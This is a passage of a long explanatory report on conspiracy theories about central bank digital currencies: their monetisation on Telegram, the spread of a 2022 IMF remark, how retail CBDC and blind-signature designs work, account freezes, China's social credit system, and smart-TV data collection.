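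The draft measures three ways of raising money.

| Method | What the researchers found | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding for a project | 2,249 projects, which raised $65.9 million from about 906,000 backers | How many backers came from Telegram |
| Donations to a person or channel | About $266,000 a month on two platforms, and $910,000 in all on two others | Amounts on PayPal, which had two-thirds of the links |
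| Commission on sales | 34,543 Amazon and eBay links that pay the person who posted them | The commission earned |

Crowdfunding makes up nearly all of the headline total, but it is a poor measure of what the channels earn. If a channel promoted a project, everything the project raised is counted, even if most of the donors never used Telegram. The most widely shared project supported the Freedom Convoy, the 2022 protest by Canadian lorry drivers against Covid-19 rules. It raised $9.7 million, which was meant for the protesters, not the 247 channels that shared the link. The researchers also checked the 98 projects that had each raised more than $200,000 and found that 51 had aims unrelated to conspiracy theories. It is unclear from the draft whether the total excludes the money those 51 raised.

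One problem with the donation figures is that the biggest earner in this study of conspiracy promoters was a podcast that criticizes them. QAnon Anonymous investigates and mocks QAnon, the theory that a secret cabal of child abusers holds power. The podcast took $87,955 on Patreon in September 2023, a third of the monthly Patreon income in the study.

According to the paper's summary, most conspiracy channels "actively seek to profit from their subscribers". But in the paper's own count, which ignores forwarded messages, 78.6 percent of the channels used none of the three methods. The share of channels that make money is probably higher than the remaining 21.4 percent, because the researchers did not count income from video advertising or from promoters' own shops. They found about 153,000 links to pages that looked like shops or donation pages, but had no practical way to check them all.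 Only about 0.4 percent of messages in 2022 appealed for money.

More than half of the Amazon products were books, many of them self-published. In the German-language community, 549 channels used the same Amazon partner code, so the commission from all of them went to one account. Another 35 channels advertised white pine needles on the marketplace Etsy for $150, with a guide to surviving Covid-19. The guide discouraged people from going to hospital and recommended tea made from the needles. A reader who followed this advice could come to serious harm.

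### A few channels supply most of the forwarded messages

*Characterizing the Dynamics of Conspiracy-Related German Telegram Conversations during COVID-19* (Höldrich, Angermaier and colleagues, 2026) examines who supplies the messages that others forward. An anonymous archivist had saved thousands of public German-language chats by following forwarded messages from one chat to the next. The researchers removed chats with no conspiracy content, which left 5,678 chats with 56 million messages from September 2015 to August 2022. About half of the chats were channels, and the rest were groups in which members could talk to each other.

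Even in these chats, most of the talk was not about conspiracy theories. The researchers ran a program trained to recognise them on every message longer than 150 characters. In the average chat, it flagged 16 percent of those messages.

The top tenth of chats accounted for 94 percent of all forwarded messages. These big suppliers seldom promoted each other. The correlation between how often a chat's messages were forwarded and how often its neighbours' messages were forwarded was slightly negative, at −0.11. The suppliers' messages went mostly to ordinary chats that neither supplied nor collected much forwarded material. A person could therefore come across a leading promoter's claims in a quiet local group without looking for them.

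Höldrich and colleagues conclude that moderators could in principle cut off most of the forwarded material by acting against the few big suppliers, but that removing any one supplier would do little to the others, because they work independently.

Messages also stayed in circulation for some time. About 76 percent of forwards happened within a day of the original post, and 95.5 percent within a month. On Twitter, by comparison, 95.5 percent of posts had stopped attracting a meaningful number of views after 24 hours. The comparison is loose because, as Höldrich and colleagues acknowledge, forwarding a message takes more effort than seeing one. Activity peaked on 20 January 2021, the day of Joe Biden's inauguration, and had fallen to its pre-pandemic level by spring 2022.

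The archive contained the originals of only about half the messages that its chats had forwarded, so large suppliers may be missing from it. The researchers also deliberately left analysis of the messages' content for later work, so the study can't show whether a post about digital money travelled further than one about vaccines.

Telegram has changed since then too. Höldrich and colleagues chose it partly because it had no system for recommending content, so they could watch people spread messages unaided. By December 2024 it was suggesting "similar channels" to its users, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Telegram's toxic recommendations perpetuate extremism* (2024). Users can now reach a new channel without anyone forwarding a message, which a map of forwards would miss.

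### A coin with a part in the plot

Some versions of the story involve a product that listeners can buy, such as XRP, a cryptocurrency associated with Ripple, a San Francisco company that sells payment technology to banks. Some of its fans think XRP will become the world's only currency after the Great Reset. If they persuaded enough people, its price would rise and existing holders would gain.

In *Ripple/XRP in the Great Reset Conspiracy Theory*, Wojtasik and Šteger (2024) searched for this idea in Polish and Slovenian posts from 2022 and 2023. They chose the most popular relevant group or profile in each language on Facebook, Twitter and Telegram.

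The study found very little, since the Slovenian Facebook group (19,000 members) and the Polish one (10,000) talked mainly about investing, and nothing on Slovenian Telegram linked XRP to the Great Reset. The exception was a Polish Telegram group called Królicza Nora (Rabbit Hole), whose 75 members mentioned the World Economic Forum more than 100 times. One post there also mentioned Freemasons, Jews and the war in Ukraine.

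Members of Rabbit Hole expected XRP to be part of an oppressive system that would give its operators full control over people's finances. One member said that a few million people might "accidentally become millionaires", and that this would make no difference to the planners. A person can evidently fear a currency and also hope to get rich from it. However, the researchers studied posts and did not establish what anyone owned.

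One group of 75 people is weak evidence for Wojtasik and Šteger's conclusion that platforms such as Telegram play a crucial role in spreading conspiracy theories. Their data better support the more modest finding that cryptocurrency fans look like a ready audience for the Great Reset story, although people in most of the places the researchers checked were talking about prices and court cases.

### From an IMF seminar to "Enslave Humanity"

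Many claims about digital money begin with something an official really said or a company really published. VERA Files' *Digital bank transactions NOT restricted 5 km away from home* (2024) examines a Facebook video from the Philippines about a supposed ban on digital payments more than five kilometres from home. The video misread 2020 remarks by Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements. AAP FactCheck's *Chinese 'social credit' linked to NZ cash claims* found that supposed evidence of Chinese social credit was a video explaining a pay-later scheme in the app WeChat. Sellers can also cause the confusion themselves. A private company calling itself the Digital Currency Monetary Authority announced a coin in a press release that quoted an International Monetary Fund (IMF) official. Full Fact pointed out that the official was not talking about the coin, which some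 readers took for an IMF currency.

The spread of one remark can be traced almost from start to finish. On 14 October 2022 the IMF held a seminar in Washington on whether CBDCs could help people without bank accounts. The 63-minute recording, *CBDCs for Financial Inclusion* (2022), has 1,324 views on the IMF's own page. In it Bo Li, the IMF's deputy managing director and a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said that agencies and companies could program a CBDC for targeted policies. His examples were welfare payments, consumption coupons and food stamps.

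The next day Nick Anthony, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted the clip on Twitter. Crowdfund Insider (2022) reproduced the post, in which Anthony wrote that a CBDC would let governments control what people could buy. Li had been talking about benefits, and food stamps already limit what people can buy. Anthony left out that context, but readers could see that the comment was his and could watch the clip.

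*IMF exec touts CBDC programmability, Communist China style credit scoring* (2022) appeared on the technology news site The Sociable on 17 October. It credited an editor at the site TruthTalk UK with a Twitter thread that had made 222,000 impressions, and said the clip had been viewed nearly half a million times in three days. These figures come from a promoter and may include people who scrolled past, but they suggest that far more people saw the clip than opened the recording on the IMF's page.

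The Sociable also reported Li's remark that lenders in China could use records of a person's spending, such as how many coffees they bought each day, to work out a credit score and offer a loan. Using the data this way is intrusive, but it concerns borrowing.

The remark then spread by several routes at once. Roberts (2022) reported it for the Epoch Times in *Central Bank Digital Currencies Would Let Governments Control What People Spend Money*, and by 18 October the story had reached a personal blog by way of ZeroHedge. The story opens by saying that the IMF itself has said CBDCs could let a government control people's spending, which presents the critics' reading as the IMF's position. A tracking link belonging to the American broadcaster Glenn Beck leads to the same text, so a newsletter probably carried it as well.

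Li's remark reached ordinary news in Nigeria, where the newspaper BusinessDay printed a garbled version. BusinessDay and Roberts both date the event to 15 October, a day after it took place. A shared mistake like this often means that one writer copied the other or both used the same source.

The story changed most on the survivalist and conspiracy sites. Survival Magazine's *CBDC Should Be Used Alongside Social Credit System to Enslave Humanity* attributed new words to Li and gave his name as "Bi Li". *FAKE NEWS*, an article by the Romanian fact-checking site Veridica, traced another version of the story. The British site The Exposé published its own interpretation of the seminar, and the Romanian site ActiveNews published a translation. By then the story described the lender's credit score as a "Chinese-style social credit system".

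On 29 November 2022, the prophecy blog that reposted the Five Eyes story in 2026 also published Prophecy Update's *105 Countries Exploring CBDCs* (2022). The article quotes Li's remark almost word for word, including the mention of food stamps, and more accurately than the business newspaper did.

| Version | How it describes the power |
|---|---|
| Li, as quoted by Prophecy Update | Money "precisely targeted for what kind of people can own" and for what use |
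| Anthony's comment | Government could "precisely control what people can and cannot spend their money on" |
| Survival Magazine, as a quotation from Li | "we can precisely control what people can and can't own" |
| The Exposé's story, as quoted by Veridica | CBDCs can determine "what people shall or shall not buy" |

Survival Magazine's invented quotation is closer to Anthony's comment than to anything Li said. The writer may have mistaken a caption for a transcript, but the resemblance does not prove it. Survival Magazine's sentence on social credit also nearly matches one that Veridica quotes from the Romanian translation, so the magazine's article and the translation very likely share a source.

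In its reply, Veridica concedes that a former Chinese central banker was not the best choice of speaker. It also points out that Romania had already cancelled thousands of social cards without any new currency, because people had used them for the wrong purposes.

In April 2023, *Here's why social media panic over digital currency is overblown* (Cercone, 2023) described a flurry of posts claiming that the government planned to abolish cash and control citizens. The argument reached Congress that September, when Norbert Michel, who directs Cato's centre for monetary policy, testified to a House subcommittee. Michel (2023) cited Anthony's research and warned that a government could use a CBDC to limit alcohol purchases, or to restrict spending to "essential" businesses in a lockdown. Cato has long-standing reasons to oppose a CBDC, so the clip may have played no part in the invitation to testify.

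The Sociable, which had helped launch the story, then reported the hearing in *Programmable CBDC may lead to serious abuses of power* (2023), with Michel's warning in the headline. A reader who had seen the clip there in 2022 now saw an expert tell lawmakers much the same thing, and could easily take this as independent confirmation. The Sociable also reused Li's sentence in an article about a World Economic Forum panel in June 2023, printing it just after Christine Lagarde, the head of the European Central Bank, had said that a central bank's money "cannot be programmable". Politicians have since adopted the language of control. *Whip Emmer's CBDC Ban Legislation Sent to Senate* (2026), from Tom Emmer's office, quotes the congressman calling a CBDC a "weaponized surveillance tool".

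### Who gains, and whether they mean it

In mid-2025 My Patriot Supply, an American company that sells emergency food, published an article that tells nearly all of the combined story. Its "preparedness advisor" joins AI, digital identity, smart electricity grids, CBDCs and the end of private ownership into a future in which elites own "the grid, the currency, and the narrative". The advisor tells readers to stock up on long-term emergency food, buy solar panels and collect goods to barter. The article leads readers step by step to the food, which the company sells.

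Promoters can use the same fear to sell coins as an escape or a windfall. New Lines Magazine's *Republican Politics and Crypto Scams* describes Harvey Barnard, a teacher and engineer who mailed a plan to reform money and taxes to members of Congress in the 1990s. Believers later decided that Congress had secretly passed the plan and that a mass cancellation of debts was coming. That promise is useful to anyone selling a currency for the new era.

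Respectable businesses also have a stake, because a successful digital dollar would take business from both banks and stablecoin companies. Crowdfund Insider noted that stablecoin issuers saw worries about government control as a competitive advantage. At the 2023 hearing, a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, which speaks for large American banks, warned that a CBDC would draw deposits away from them. Both industries can oppose a digital dollar without telling any story about a takeover.

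None of this shows that the promoters are insincere. Someone who truly expects the shops to close might well sell emergency food, and would give the same warnings as a cynic. Private statements are better evidence of what people believe. In 2023, court filings in a defamation suit against Fox News revealed that some of its hosts had privately dismissed the election fraud claims the network was airing. No comparable evidence is public about the promoters in this section. A claim can be true even if the person repeating it doesn't believe it, so a sales motive is a reason to check the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

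Money can also shape the stories without anyone lying. A writer who tries ten topics and sees that the frightening ones bring in subscribers will probably write more of those, and a writer whose calm newsletter doesn't make money may have to stop. Over time, a larger share of newsletters will be frightening. This is plausible, but Imperati and colleagues could not test it because they had no figures for subscriptions that writers sell on their own sites.

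### Chatbots as witnesses

A chatbot can also be the source of a story. Wojtasik and Šteger mention a case from December 2022, within about a week of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT told a user that XRP was not a real blockchain (the type of shared ledger on which most cryptocurrencies run) because Ripple had "ultimate control" of it. Ripple's chief technology officer publicly rejected this. People in the cryptocurrency world had complained for years that Ripple had too much influence over XRP, so the chatbot may have combined things people had already written.

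The same thing can happen when a user asks a chatbot whether CBDCs will enslave humanity, gets a long and fluent yes, and posts a screenshot as if it revealed a secret plan. A language model has no access to the private plans of central banks. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, having learned from text that includes prophecy blogs and newsletters as well as central bank reports. The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, and a screenshot may omit earlier messages in which the user told the chatbot what role to play. A reader can test such a post by putting the opposite question to the same chatbot in a new conversation. If it argues just as fluently that CBDCs will set people free, neither answer is evidence of what central banks intend.

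The XRP case shows that a chatbot can start a rumour, but one anecdote from 2022 doesn't show how often the much more capable systems of 2026 agree with such claims. To measure that, researchers would need to ask several current models the same questions about digital money, in both neutral and leading versions, and repeat each one many times. To learn whether mistaken answers spread, they would also have to count how many people share them.

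### How much carries over to AI takeover

None of these studies measured the spread of claims about AI takeover. Both Telegram collections end in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The XRP study's data run to the end of 2023 but come from searches for Ripple and the Great Reset.

Some of the older findings probably still apply. A small number of sources supply most of what people share on many subjects, and the same is likely true of AI. Activity also seems likely to surge around dramatic events, and an AI-related failure at a large bank could trigger a surge as lockdowns did in 2020. The income figures are a weaker guide because so much of the money went to protests and legal costs, which have no obvious equivalent in a story about rogue machines.

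The 5G theory and stories of AI takeover may differ most in how they spread. Believers in the 5G theory had to get around the scientific consensus, whereas some of the best-known warnings about AI takeover come from AI researchers and appear in ordinary newspapers. Counting only posts in conspiracy channels would miss most of the audience for those warnings. If a study instead counted every post that mentions AI takeover, it would group researchers' worries about misaligned systems with the decades-old plan Hohmann describes. A useful study would have to record whether each post blames AI itself or the people using it.

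## What could governments do with a digital currency, and where do such currencies stand?

Dowd's beef quota would require a *retail* CBDC, one that the public can spend in shops. Central banks are also developing *wholesale* CBDCs, which only banks and other financial institutions would use, to settle payments among themselves. Fears about shopping and travel concern the retail kind, and how realistic they are depends largely on who keeps the records.

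### How a retail CBDC works

Every digital currency needs a ledger, a record of who holds how much. In most retail designs the central bank runs the ledger or appoints someone to run it, while commercial banks and payment companies deal with the public. These companies check customers' identities, supply the app and pass on payment instructions, but the customer's money is still a claim on the central bank.

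In *Retail Central Bank Digital Currency*, Goodell, Al Nakib and Aste (2024) reviewed the American, British and European proposals and found this arrangement in all three. They object to calling the customer's part of it a "wallet", because the provider controls what is inside. They argue that such a currency hardly differs from a bank deposit, and that a provider that controls access to people's money can restrict or block its use.

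A digital currency can take two forms. In an *account* design, the ledger holds a balance for each user and updates it with every payment, so a person's payments are linked and the operator can lock the balance. In a *token* design, the money consists of separate digital items that anyone with the right key can spend, so two payments by the same person need not be linked. Tokens do not guarantee privacy, though. Bitcoin uses them, and investigators can still trace bitcoins from one owner to the next because the ledger is public.

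Some designs also allow offline payments, in which value passes directly between two phones or cards. The system can't check these payments against a ledger as they happen, so it relies on a secure chip to stop people from spending the same money twice. Designers usually limit the amounts in case someone breaks the chip's security. A person who loses the device may lose the money too, as with cash.

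### One purchase under two designs

Suppose a customer buys a book for €12. In a centralised account design, the payment has four steps.

1. The shop's terminal sends the amount and the shop's identifier to the customer's phone.
2. The customer approves, and the customer's bank confirms who is paying and passes the instruction to the central ledger.
3. The ledger subtracts €12 from the customer's balance and adds it to the shop's.
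4. The customer and the shop both receive a confirmation.

The bank now knows who paid which shop, how much and when. The central bank may see names, or only code numbers that the banks can match to people. Code numbers offer some protection, but they still link each person's payments together, so an investigator who gets one name from a bank can connect it to that person's whole payment history. As with a card payment, neither institution learns which book was bought.

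The best-known private alternative uses *blind signatures*, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. Making one is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the slip inside, which the signer never sees.

1. The customer's phone picks a random serial number, m, for a new token. It disguises the number by multiplying it by r^e, where r is another random number and e is part of the central bank's public key.
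2. The customer's bank takes the value of the token from the customer's account, and the central bank signs the disguised number with its secret key, d.
3. The phone divides the result by r. What remains is m^d, a valid signature on a serial number that the central bank has never seen.
4. The customer gives m and m^d to the shop, which forwards them. The central bank checks the signature, makes sure that nobody has already spent the token, and credits the shop.

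All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a number n. In a toy example, n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, the serial number is 5 and r = 2. The phone sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The central bank signs it by working out 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the phone divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check the signature by working out 14³, which leaves the serial number, 5.

The central bank saw 7 and 28 when the customer withdrew the token, and 5 and 14 when the shop presented it. It cannot match the two pairs, however powerful its computers, because for any withdrawal and any purchase, some value of r would connect the two. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can forge the signatures.

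| | Central account | Blind-signature token |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank sees | Customer, shop, amount and time | Customer and amount withdrawn |
| Central bank sees | A linked series of payments, under a name or a code | The shop and the amount, but not the customer |
| Who can stop the customer from paying | Whoever can lock the balance | Nobody, once the customer has the token, although the bank can refuse further withdrawals |

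The shop has to present the token to get its money, so it is not anonymous and tax inspectors can see its takings. Goodell and colleagues argue that this combination would satisfy rules against tax evasion and money laundering, and they criticise the US Federal Reserve's 2022 discussion paper for ignoring it. One weakness is that a customer who withdraws exactly €12 and spends it a minute later may be easy to identify from the timing. Another is that a central bank could still impose spending rules, for example by signing anonymous tokens that expire.

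The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, built a prototype along these lines in 2023, so central bankers know the option exists, but they have mostly not taken it. *Central Bank Digital Currencies* (Nijsse and Pinto, 2026) compares 20 projects and finds that strong privacy features appear in proposals but are dropped before launch. It attributes this to regulators' demands to see payments, the extra computing, the problem of who bears liability, and the incentives of the institutions involved.

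None of these causes requires a secret plan, and Nijsse and Pinto write that one cannot tell from public documents whether central banks are deliberately vague about their systems. But the harm to citizens' privacy is the same whatever the reason. For people who worry about surveillance, this pattern is better evidence than most of the quotations they share.

### Rules inside the money

The European Commission's 2023 draft law on the digital euro allows conditional payments but states that the digital euro "shall not be programmable money", which it defines as units with built-in logic that stops them from being fully interchangeable. The European Central Bank has repeatedly taken the same position.

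Sceptics correctly reply that a later government could change the rule, although amending a European law takes a public vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of governments. Goodell and colleagues raise a harder problem: if one body both processes payments and sets the rules, nothing technical prevents it from changing them without warning. The protection in such a system is legal, so its strength depends on the courts and legislatures.

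Other central banks want programmable money. In February 2024 the Reserve Bank of India announced that it would add programmability to its digital rupee, so that government agencies could limit benefit payments to defined purposes and employers could do the same with travel expenses. The money could also be programmed to expire after a set period or to work only in a certain area. These powers are close to the ones that takeover stories describe, and the bank announced them as useful features.

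China has tested money that expires. In October 2020, Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each, then about $30, in the digital yuan, or e-CNY. The winners could spend it only in participating shops in one district from 12 to 18 October, after which the authorities took back what was left. Other cities ran similar trials. The money was a gift, much like a shop voucher, and the e-CNY that people buy with their own savings does not expire. Still, the trials show that a state can issue digital currency with an expiry date.

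Remarks by two officials have done the most to spread fear of such rules. On 19 October 2020 Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, spoke on the online panel announced in the IMF's *Cross-Border Payments* (2020). According to the IMF's record, he said that with a CBDC the central bank would have "absolute control on the rules and regulations" governing the currency's use, and the technology to enforce them.

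FXStreet's hostile commentary *Bank of international settlements chief talks "absolute control"* (2021) quotes him at more length. He had just contrasted a CBDC with cash, pointing out that nobody knows who is using a $100 bill today. CriptoNoticias' *Con moneda digital bancos centrales tendrán control absoluto* adds that he called the greater control good news.

The quotation is therefore genuine, and its context does not make it harmless. Carstens was comparing a CBDC with anonymous cash, and he preferred the CBDC, which gives the issuer more control. But he was describing what an issuer could do, and he did not propose to stop anyone from buying anything. The BIS does not issue money to the public or decide how any country designs its currency. FXStreet's commentary nevertheless describes him as "planning" for absolute control of everyone's money.

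Bo Li's 2022 remark about programming welfare payments and food stamps is more specific and describes programmable money in the strict sense. The Indian announcement shows that Li was not alone in wanting it. Both concern money that a government or employer gives out for a specific purpose. To impose Dowd's quota, a government would have to put such rules on wages and savings, which neither Li nor the Reserve Bank of India proposed.

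### Where the currencies stand in late 2026

Nijsse and Pinto cite a Human Rights Foundation count of ten countries where people can already use a CBDC: the Bahamas, China, India, Iran, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, the Solomon Islands, Russia and Thailand. Several of these are pilots. Nijsse and Pinto also cite a figure from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, of 122 countries actively exploring a CBDC in May 2026. *The Digital Dollar Freeze* (2026), an article from the law firm Baker McKenzie, cites a count of more than 140 from the same think tank. "Exploring" can mean anything from a research paper to a national trial, so neither total is a good guide to how many people will ever pay with a CBDC.

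The United States has banned a central bank digital currency (CBDC) for now. On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14178, which prohibits federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting one. That July the House of Representatives debated and passed a stricter bill, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Anti-CBDC Surveillance State Act* (2025). The bill would forbid the Federal Reserve to issue a CBDC, directly or through banks, or to test or study one. It defines a CBDC as a direct liability of the Federal Reserve, in dollars, that is "widely available to the general public". Maxine Waters, who led the opposition in the debate, said the bill would also ban wholesale currencies, but the definition seems to exclude them.

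A shorter ban became law first, as part of a housing act. Section 1101 "pauses" the Federal Reserve from issuing a CBDC, according to the official summary, *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Office of Sen. Van Hollen, 2026). Baker McKenzie says the ban ends on 31 December 2030. Trump refused to sign the act because of a dispute over an elections bill, and it became law without his signature on 11 July 2026 (CBS News, *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it*, 2026).

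In the United States, then, the third step of the October story is illegal. To introduce a CBDC after a cyberattack, the government would first have to get Congress to repeal a ban that both parties had just voted for. It would also need a working system, and Trump ordered agencies to stop building one.

The European Union, by contrast, is moving toward a digital euro. On 9 July 2026 its parliament voted 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, to open negotiations with member governments on the currency, according to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026). The talks were to begin four days later, according to Bonini's *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (2026). Euronews' *Digitaler Euro* (2026) puts its introduction at 2029. The main aim is to depend less on American payment companies, and the currency is not supposed to replace cash, according to trend's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen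 über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026).

Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation* lists the main features of the parliament's position. Online payments would use accounts, and offline payments would use value stored on the user's device. Banks and financial technology companies would distribute the currency, which would be free to use and pay no interest. The Commission would cap how much each person could hold, and businesses could not keep a balance for more than 24 hours.

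The cap is meant to stop people from moving too much money out of their bank accounts and into the new currency. It fits badly with the idea of a single state money that replaces all others, because people would have to keep most of their savings elsewhere. Under the Commission's draft, neither the central bank nor the customer's provider would keep records of individual offline payments. For online payments, the provider would know who the customer is, and the central bank would see data that does not directly identify anyone. The digital euro would therefore be about as private as a bank card when used online, and closer to cash when used offline.

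British officials have described a similar division. The Bank of England has promised that neither it nor the government would know users' personal details, but it has also said, with the Treasury, that a digital pound "would not be anonymous". RUSI's commentary warns that the second statement feeds the fear of surveillance. Both statements can be true because a private wallet company would know the customer's name, but the promise would not stop a court from ordering that company to hand over a customer's details.

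China has by far the largest system, the e-CNY. By the end of November 2025, according to the People's Bank of China, people had opened 230 million personal wallets, and users had made 3.48 billion payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan. Goodell and Al Nakib (2021), in *The Development of Central Bank Digital Currency in China*, describe its "managed anonymity": the central bank promised privacy for small payments, but authorised operators open and run the wallets. Goodell and Al Nakib argue this makes the system work more like bank accounts than cash. The smallest wallets need only a phone number, but Chinese phone numbers are registered to real names, so the state can identify the holder.

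Since January 2026, Chinese banks have paid interest on e-CNY in verified wallets and treated the balances as their own liabilities. Much of the e-CNY, the world's best-known CBDC, now looks more like a bank deposit than digital cash and may no longer be a CBDC in the strict sense.

Elsewhere, few people have adopted digital currencies. Nigeria launched the eNaira in October 2021, and an IMF study in 2023 found that in a typical week 98.5 percent of the wallets went unused. In the Bahamas, the Sand Dollar still made up less than 1 percent of the currency in circulation four years after its launch. A government cannot control much spending through a currency that hardly anyone uses, unless it also takes away the alternatives.

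### Freezing money without a CBDC

Governments can already cut people off from their money through ordinary banks. The best-known recent case is Canada's response to the 2022 Freedom Convoy, which blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings.

On 14 February the government declared an emergency, and the next day it ordered banks to stop serving anyone taking part in the banned gatherings. The banks did not need a court order, and the government protected them from lawsuits. The police gave the banks the names of organisers and of people whose vehicles were in the blockades, but said they did not hand over donor lists. Banks froze about 280 accounts and other financial products, holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so spouses lost access too. The government ended the emergency on 23 February, and the banks released most of the money within days.

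A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. But in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that the financial order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in January 2026. The protesters were right that the state had overstepped, but the first ruling came almost two years after they needed the money.

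Canada had no CBDC then and still does not, but people who cite the case as a warning about digital currency have a reasonable argument. Each bank had to search its own records for the names, and a single ledger of accounts would have made the job faster and easier to extend to thousands of people. Blind-signature tokens would have made it harder than it was, because nobody could have frozen money that the protesters had already withdrawn. The danger comes from the currency's design and from weak legal limits, and banning CBDCs would not remove the power that Canada used.

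Governments can also restrict purchases through ordinary banking. From 2016, Australia paid some welfare recipients most of their benefits on a bank card that did not work for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals. A new government abolished the card after the 2022 election. Goodell and colleagues mention both the card and the Canadian freezes as examples of what can happen when people do not hold their own money.

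Stablecoin companies can freeze money even more directly. A stablecoin exists as entries in a program on a blockchain, and the programs behind the two largest coins include a blacklist. When the issuer adds an address to the list, the program blocks transfers from it. In August 2022 the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and Circle, the company behind USDC, froze about $75,000 in coins at the sanctioned addresses. Tether, its larger rival, has frozen billions of dollars' worth of its own coin, mostly over suspected crime.

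The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires American stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze or destroy coins when they receive a lawful order. His administration has therefore rejected a CBDC as a threat to freedom while promoting a private digital dollar that the authorities can order frozen. People can choose between stablecoin issuers, and a court can review an order, but someone who fears that the authorities will block their spending has little reason to feel safer with a stablecoin.

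### What China's social credit system does

Many accounts of CBDCs end by discussing China's social credit system. RUSI notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., while running for president, cited an alleged connection between that system and the e-CNY. In the popular version, an AI watches every citizen, calculates a single score for each, and blocks access to the money of anyone whose score falls too low.

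China has no such national score. After the government published a plan for social credit in 2014, courts, ministries and cities ran a collection of databases, blacklists and local experiments. Much of this work deals with companies that break rules on, for example, tax, food safety and pollution. Some cities gave residents points. Rongcheng, the most famous, started everyone at 1,000, then added points for good deeds and deducted them for offences such as dangerous driving. Few cities went that far, and the central government later told local authorities to stop punishing people without a legal basis.

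People also confuse the government's system with Sesame Credit, a private score from Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. A customer with a high score can rent a bicycle without a deposit. The score works like a loyalty scheme combined with a credit rating and does not measure political obedience.

The real system can still be harsh. The Supreme People's Court keeps a public list of people who have not obeyed court judgments, usually by not paying a debt, and people on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. By mid-2019 the authorities had blocked almost 27 million purchases of air tickets and 6 million of rail tickets. The ban works through the identity number every passenger must give, so it applies however they pay. No public rule or documented case links the use of an e-CNY wallet to a social credit score. China's government could probably build such a link, but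 the travel bans show that it can already block purchases without one.

### Six claims against the record

The claim that governments will abolish cash has some basis in recent history. In 2016 India cancelled banknotes that made up 86 percent of its cash by value, six years before it tried out a digital rupee. In late 2022 Nigeria's central bank replaced its larger notes, capped withdrawals and told people to use electronic payments, including the eNaira. Cash ran out, crowds attacked banks, and in March 2023 the Supreme Court kept the old notes legal until the end of the year. Both governments suddenly made cash scarce, but they also issued new notes, so neither tried to end cash altogether. In richer countries, cash use is declining mostly because customers prefer to pay by card or phone.

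The claim about AI is already half true. Banks and card networks run fraud checks that can score a payment and refuse it within a fraction of a second. In October 2025 the European Central Bank chose Feedzai, a Portuguese company whose software uses AI, to help detect fraud in digital euro payments. The AI Dowd describes would also allow or refuse each purchase, but its purpose would be to limit how much beef people eat, for example, rather than to catch stolen cards. People would have to decide to use it that way, and no central bank has announced that it will let an AI system set the rules of a currency.

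| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The state will see every purchase | Technically possible in part; "every" is exaggerated | A central account ledger can link all of a person's payments, but it does not normally list the goods, and cash remains outside it |
| The state will ban certain purchases | Shown for benefits; unsupported for wages and savings | Australia's welfare card used ordinary banking, and India has announced similar rules for its digital rupee |
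| Money will expire | Shown for giveaways; unsupported for people's own money | Shenzhen and other Chinese cities set deadlines on trial money |
| A CBDC will abolish cash | Unsupported as a general plan | European officials promise to keep cash, but India and Nigeria show that governments can restrict it abruptly |
| A CBDC will enforce a social credit score | Technically possible; unsupported | China has no single national score and no documented link to the e-CNY |
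| AI will run the system | Shown for fraud checks; unsupported for setting the rules | Banks already let software refuse payments, under rules that people choose |

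## How far do connected devices, digital identity and emergency powers reach?

A payment record shows where someone spent money but little else about their life. To follow a person through the day, as the combined stories describe, an authority would need records from devices, a reliable way to link them to a name, and the legal power to act on them. All three exist somewhere, but a single authority rarely has them all.

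### From a television to a profile

Data from a household device becomes surveillance in four stages.

1. The device collects something, such as a picture, a location or a list of programmes watched.
2. The company that holds the data uses it, sells it, or hands it over because a court or the police demand it.
3. Someone links it to other records through a shared detail, such as an email address, a number plate or the home's internet address.
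4. An analyst or a program searches the linked records for a person or a pattern.

Many televisions use *automatic content recognition* (ACR) to identify what is on screen. The set samples the picture, reduces each sample to a fingerprint, and compares it with a library of known programmes and advertisements. According to court filings described in CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit*, Samsung's sets captured a frame about every half second, and the results could help advertisers target people on their other devices too. State AG Report's *Texas AG Strikes Samsung Deal over Smart TV Data Collection* adds that Texas accused the company of using unclear wording to steer buyers into ACR and hiding the opt-out in several menus.

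Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026) reports that a Texas judge ordered Samsung to stop the disputed data collection in January 2026, cancelled the order almost at once because a hearing was already scheduled, and refused to issue a new one at that hearing. The two sides settled the lawsuit in February, with Samsung agreeing to collect viewing data only with informed consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* reports that the deal adds consent screens but does not ban the software, and that Samsung maintains it never broke the law.

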